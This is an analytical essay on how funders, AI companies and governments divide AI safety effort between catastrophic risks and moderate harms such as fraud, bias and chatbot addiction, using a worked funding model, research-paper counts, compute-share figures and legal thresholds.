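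Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less then. This could be right if AI companies lost value because progress had stalled. If catastrophe risk and others' spending both fell by 80%, A and s in the invented problem would also fall by 80%, and the first dollar's return, A/s, would stay the same. But if the companies lost value because of price competition, or because a government took over their work, the risk could stay the same while funding fell by 80%. The first dollar would then prevent five times as much loss as before.

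A crash in AI shares would reduce moderate harms less than it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Fraudsters could keep using models they had already downloaded, and employers could keep using biased screening software. A funder whose money doesn't depend on AI therefore has a reason to hold some in reserve for work on both kinds of harm. Large American foundations are only partly protected, because a fall in AI shares could bring down the rest of the stock market and, with it, their endowments.

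### Neglectedness in the invented problem

Suppose other people's spending on catastrophes rises from $100 million to $500 million and nothing else changes. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the first dollar the funder adds now prevents 20 cents of expected loss (100 ÷ 500), down from $1.00. Even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on moderate harms prevents 50 cents (200 ÷ 400). The funder should therefore spend the whole $100 million on moderate harms.

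If the yearly probability is 1%, the answer is the opposite. The first dollar for catastrophes prevents $2.00 of harm and the hundred-millionth prevents $1.67, while the first dollar for moderate harms prevents 67 cents. The table shows two more cases.

| Others' spending on catastrophes | Others' spending on moderate harms | Best use of the $100 million at 0.1% | Best use at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
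| $100 million | $300 million | $67 million to catastrophes | All to catastrophes |
| $500 million | $300 million | All to moderate harms | All to catastrophes |
| $1 billion | $300 million | All to moderate harms | All to catastrophes |
| $1 billion | $100 million | All to moderate harms | All to moderate harms |

The funder doesn't know the true yearly probability of a catastrophe, but its credences average about 0.1%, so it should use the 0.1% column. It stops funding catastrophe research once others spend about $201 million on it. If others spend $500 million, the funder would need to believe the yearly probability was above 0.25% to give this research any money, and above 0.4% to give it all of its money.

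In the last row, others spend ten times as much on catastrophes as on moderate harms. This is roughly the ratio between Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments in 2026 and Humanity AI's average pledge of $100 million per year. Even a funder that was certain of a 1% yearly probability of catastrophe would then give everything to moderate harms. But $100 million underestimates total spending on moderate harms, because it leaves out the banks, police forces and technology companies that already fight fraud. The last row therefore applies only to a moderate harm that those organisations neglect.

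The table also holds the danger constant while spending grows. Coefficient Giving is spending more partly because its staff think powerful AI is closer than they used to believe. If the yearly probability and others' spending both rose fivefold, from 0.1% and $100 million to 0.5% and $500 million, the first dollar would still prevent $1.00 of harm. The best amount for catastrophes would rise from $67 million to the funder's full $100 million, because the funder's money would be a smaller addition to the total, so its returns would fall more slowly. A large increase in others' spending is therefore a reason to recheck the probability, not just to move to another cause.

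The estimated value of the next dollar depends on whether neglectedness means yearly spending or all spending so far. Coefficient Giving's yearly spending has almost tripled, which under logarithmic returns would cut the value of the next dollar by about two-thirds. But Cotton-Barratt's original formula uses all past spending on a problem. If donors had spent $3 billion before 2026 and then added $1 billion, the next dollar would lose only a quarter of its value. The total is a better measure for research, since earlier discoveries remain useful, while yearly spending is better for work that people have to repeat, such as testing each new model.

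Unspent money doesn't make a problem less neglected. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. An outside donor who can find good projects could therefore still achieve a lot, especially as Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting some good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. But it is difficult to tell those good proposals from the ones that experienced grantmakers rejected for good reasons.

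Outside donors also need to know what Coefficient Giving would have done without them. If it would have funded the same project, their gift only frees its money for something else, perhaps another safety project or mosquito nets. In the invented problem, this can't happen because others never change their spending. That assumption is less realistic for catastrophes than for moderate harms, because Coefficient Giving dominates the funding for work on catastrophes. A donor can partly test it by asking Coefficient Giving whether it plans to fund the project.

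Some work on catastrophes receives much less money than the totals suggest. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in 2026, a fraction of what it expects to commit to AI. A funder worried about AI-assisted pandemics could reasonably use the biosecurity figure for s, but would then also have to use a smaller A, because pandemics are only one way AI could kill a million people.

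## How laboratories, governments and researchers divide their effort

Grants pay for only part of the work on AI safety. Companies and governments do much of the rest, and they rarely break down their safety budgets by type of harm. The evidence on how they divide their effort comes instead from published papers, a few figures on computing power, and the rules on which harms a company has to study.

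### Papers by topic

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team searched them for words such as "safety" and "bias", then used a language model to check the results. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model also sorted into eight topics.

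Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before a model's release, while universities published far more on ethics and bias. But these topics don't separate catastrophes from moderate harms. "Alignment" covers both making a chatbot helpful and studying models that seek power, so a company that publishes mainly on alignment isn't necessarily concentrating on catastrophes.

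A separate keyword search comes closer to covering moderate harms. The table divides each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a company paper.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
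| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues put the total at 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, and conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects. Those percentages exaggerate the neglect because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Multiplying each row's paper count by its safety share gives about 114 safety papers, roughly a sixth of the safety research in the sample. The keywords also miss many relevant papers. They include "phishing" but not "fraud" or "scam", and a paper on discrimination counts only if it uses another listed word, such as "hiring".

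None of the 22 papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the harms at issue in the Character.AI lawsuits.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of older work, gives a different impression of the field. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383, and assigned keywords to each by hand. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring and then badly specified systems. "Undesirable behavior", the category that includes papers on existential risk, came last. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing an existential catastrophe and has a lot in common with safety engineering in fields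 such as aviation.

Their method favours that conclusion because, as they acknowledge, they left out most preprints and everything on forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about catastrophes often publish. But they also excluded papers about a single application, which removes much of the work on moderate harms. The largest category doesn't support either side, since a classifier that handles noisy data could be useful in a hospital or a power station.

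Fellowship projects supplement the record of finished research in papers by showing what newcomers are learning to do. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme, treating each project as a bet. All four are AI safety programmes, so such a count can show which safety topics attract trainees, but not how many people elsewhere are learning to prevent fraud or discrimination.

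### Selective publishing

Companies choose what to publish, so a count of papers can badly misrepresent their work. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding results back for competitive reasons. If a company studies how attached its users become to a chatbot and keeps the results private, that study is left out of the count.

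The distortion probably varies by subject. A paper on alignment can impress customers and recruits, but a paper showing that a product makes teenagers dependent could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the count would understate company research on user harms. It may also understate work on catastrophes, because research on how a model could help someone build a weapon tends to stay private too, for better reasons.

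Citation counts are no more reliable. Company papers in the sample average 78 citations each and university papers 22, which suggests that companies have more influence over the field. But the data omit about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

### Computing power and staff

Computing power is a better measure of a company's priorities, because chips used for safety research can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power, and gave some of Anthropic's own figures. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to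 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Even a small share of Anthropic's computing budget is a large sum. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research and development took between half and three-quarters of that, safety computing cost about $300 million to $450 million in the quarter, or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical, but even if it is too high by half, the spending is comparable to the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

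The 6% figure covers all safety work, so it doesn't separate research on models that might deceive their testers from research on chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Information about protecting users often comes in case reports instead. Anthropic, for example, has described people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. These reports are useful to anyone trying to stop such abuse, but they don't show how much effort went into finding the cases.

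Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced new monitoring. The 20% figure, which OpenAI provided, measures the compute used to run monitoring, not a share of research. If monitoring adds 20% to a task's compute, it accounts for a sixth of that task's total, and the company-wide share depends on how many tasks OpenAI monitors.

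None of these company figures include the number of staff working on either kind of harm, or how safety spending is divided between catastrophes and protecting users, so funders can't use them to calculate how the companies split their effort.

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project would provide some of the missing data on how companies divide their effort. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026) add a category in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* for safeguard classifiers, the programs that monitor customers' use of a model for signs of misuse. In their hypothetical report, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4%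 to classifiers and 4% to research that doesn't advance capabilities.

Even a verified report of this kind would show little about how much effort goes to moderate harms. The same classifier may look for both scams and pathogens, and a count of chip-hours leaves out the work of people who read users' complaints.

Outside grades give some idea of what safety effort has achieved, though they don't measure the effort itself. Grey and Segerie reproduce the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index, which graded seven companies on their readiness for extreme risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and five companies got an F. Companies can therefore devote a large share of their safety work to catastrophes and still be badly prepared for one.

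### Pledges and minimum shares

Some companies and researchers have tried to fix the share of effort in advance. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Because the pledge applied to a fixed stock, it would become a smaller share of the company's total as the company acquired more computing power. If a company has 100 units, sets aside 20 for safety and triples its total every year, it has 2,700 units by the fourth year, and the 20 are about 0.7% of them.

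OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. In May 2024 both leaders of the team meant to use the computing power left, and the company disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. A pledge is easy to break when the company publishes no accounts, which is a good argument for the audits that Lifland proposes.

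In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Because the target includes ethical use, a company could presumably meet it with work on discrimination, loss of control, or any mixture of the two.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests legal minimums for how companies use their computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for "transparent" safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions, and wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company gains little from secretly advancing its models if competitors can read how it did so. Lifland and colleagues want to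 reduce existential risk, but a test based on publication would apparently also count a published study of scams toward the 25%.

The 25% minimum is a share of all computing power, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of only the computing power used for research and development. If research and development takes between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's computing power, the 6% is about 3% to 4.5% of the whole, and the minimum would require six to eight times as much.

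Larsen and Dean would instead cap the share of computing power used for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. In their example, most of the computing power freed by the cap goes to serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Classifiers and other research rise from 4% to 11% each. Serving more customers could increase fraud and bad advice unless the extra classifiers prevented this, so a measure against catastrophes might make moderate harms worse.

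The think tank IFP would rather tie the division of effort to a risk threshold than fix it in advance. If automated AI research passed the threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources from that research to wider use of existing AI, or to research on safer models and a more resilient society. This avoids burdening companies before it is necessary, but someone has to recognise in time that the threshold has been passed.

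In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum author ptd (2026) proposes requiring companies to give safety 25% of their computing power once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, and estimates that safety makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is weak, because nuclear engineers know much more about the accidents they are trying to prevent than AI safety researchers do.

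For the trigger, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. A model at 205 would then be about 150 times as dangerous as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. ptd puts the loss from the worst AI-enabled attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion. Multiplying that by 150 gives roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes ptd's figure of $700 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified, and nothing in the index supports it.

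### Where rules set the line

Laws and company policies also direct effort, because staff have to test for and document risks above a severity threshold. The rules in the table all set that threshold far below a million deaths.

| Rule | Harms that count |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
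| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | No fixed number. Companies must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |

SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The 50-person threshold is low enough that the law directs attention to mid-severity events as well as the most extreme ones. It still excludes nearly all moderate harms. Even the $893 million in losses that the FBI recorded for all AI-related scams in 2025 would fall below the $1 billion threshold if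 a single incident had caused them.

SB 53's coverage depends on the type of conduct as well as the amount of damage. It covers theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but that provision doesn't apply when a person directs the model to commit fraud, however much money victims lose.

The earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules, so a model's ability to manipulate people no longer triggered the framework's safeguards. OpenAI still has to assess that risk because it has signed the European Code, which lists harmful manipulation. The Code sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents than for assessing risks, and a single death can be enough to require a report.

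A low threshold isn't always better, because safety staff who have to write a long assessment for every harm that could injure one person may have less time for the harms that could kill thousands. Separate rules for less severe harms can avoid this. The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for systems used in hiring and credit decisions, and California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in the same year as SB 53. SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows people who are harmed to sue.

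### Government institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

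The new remit kept some present harms and dropped others, though critics could reasonably see the change as a government abandoning present harms. Fraud stayed because it is a crime with an obvious perpetrator, whereas an unfair hiring model usually involves no criminal. Equality and data protection regulators can still act against such a model, but testing the most advanced AI systems isn't their main job.

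The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new priorities included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Britain's institute began with £100 million in 2023 and had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) for 2025–26. By the estimate above, Anthropic spends more than that on safety computing every month. The institute can't match the companies' research, so its advantage lies in work they can't credibly do themselves, such as independently testing their models.

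### Whether companies already have reasons to prevent moderate harms

Companies have a commercial reason to prevent moderate harms that lose them money, and some of the paper counts by Strauss and colleagues fit this. Companies published almost as many papers as universities on factual and coding errors (24 to 28), but far fewer on misinformation, spam and phishing (8 to 53). A customer who keeps getting wrong answers may cancel a subscription, but the victim of a phishing email was probably never a customer of the company whose model wrote it. The pattern is consistent with companies mainly fixing the problems their customers notice, though the numbers are small and selective publishing could explain some of the difference.

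The law can make someone other than the victim pay for the harm. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into transferring money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. Banks therefore have a strong reason to detect cloned voices, but the company that sold the voice-cloning software does not, even though it might be able to prevent the fraud more cheaply.

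Lawsuits are supposed to hold developers accountable, but they work slowly and unevenly. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta allowed more explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families had begun suing Character.AI, and that OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on generating images of real people. These examples suggest that one company's legal trouble doesn't reliably restrain its competitors. They don't show that liability never works, and Character.AI itself eventually withdrew open-ended chat from minors. Some harms don't lead to lawsuits at all, since a person turned down by a biased screening program may never find out.

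Liability can discourage research. A company's records of conversations could show that its product manipulates users or discriminates against them, so the company has a reason not to look too closely or let anyone else look. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access. Academics would get limited samples, auditors who sign confidentiality agreements would get more, and regulators could demand records. Companies would get legal protection for sharing the data, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Lawmakers would have to limit that protection to the act of sharing, or a company could escape responsibility for a harm by disclosing it.

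The better opportunities for a research funder are probably in studying harms to people who aren't customers and harms that victims can't trace to their source, and in supporting independent measurement that companies would rather avoid.

### Uneven incentives in the invented problem

Suppose that, of the $300 million others spend on moderate harms, $270 million goes to harms that cost banks and AI companies money and $30 million to harms that cost them nothing. Suppose also that the two groups are equally preventable, so that A, which was $200 million for all moderate harms, is $100 million for each group.

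The first dollar now prevents 37 cents of loss if spent on well-covered moderate harms, $3.33 if spent on neglected ones and $1.00 if spent on catastrophes. The best division is about $85 million for neglected moderate harms, $15 million for catastrophes and nothing for well-covered harms. When the funder treated moderate harms as one area, the best division was $33 million for moderate harms and $67 million for catastrophes.

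However, low spending by others doesn't guarantee a high return. If A were only $20 million for the neglected harms and $180 million for the others, the first dollar would prevent 67 cents of harm in both groups, and the original split would still be best. The funder therefore has to find harms that companies ignore and that research could substantially reduce. Addiction to chatbots may be one, since companies profit from heavy use, but none of the papers Strauss and colleagues found on persuasion and similar behaviour covered it.
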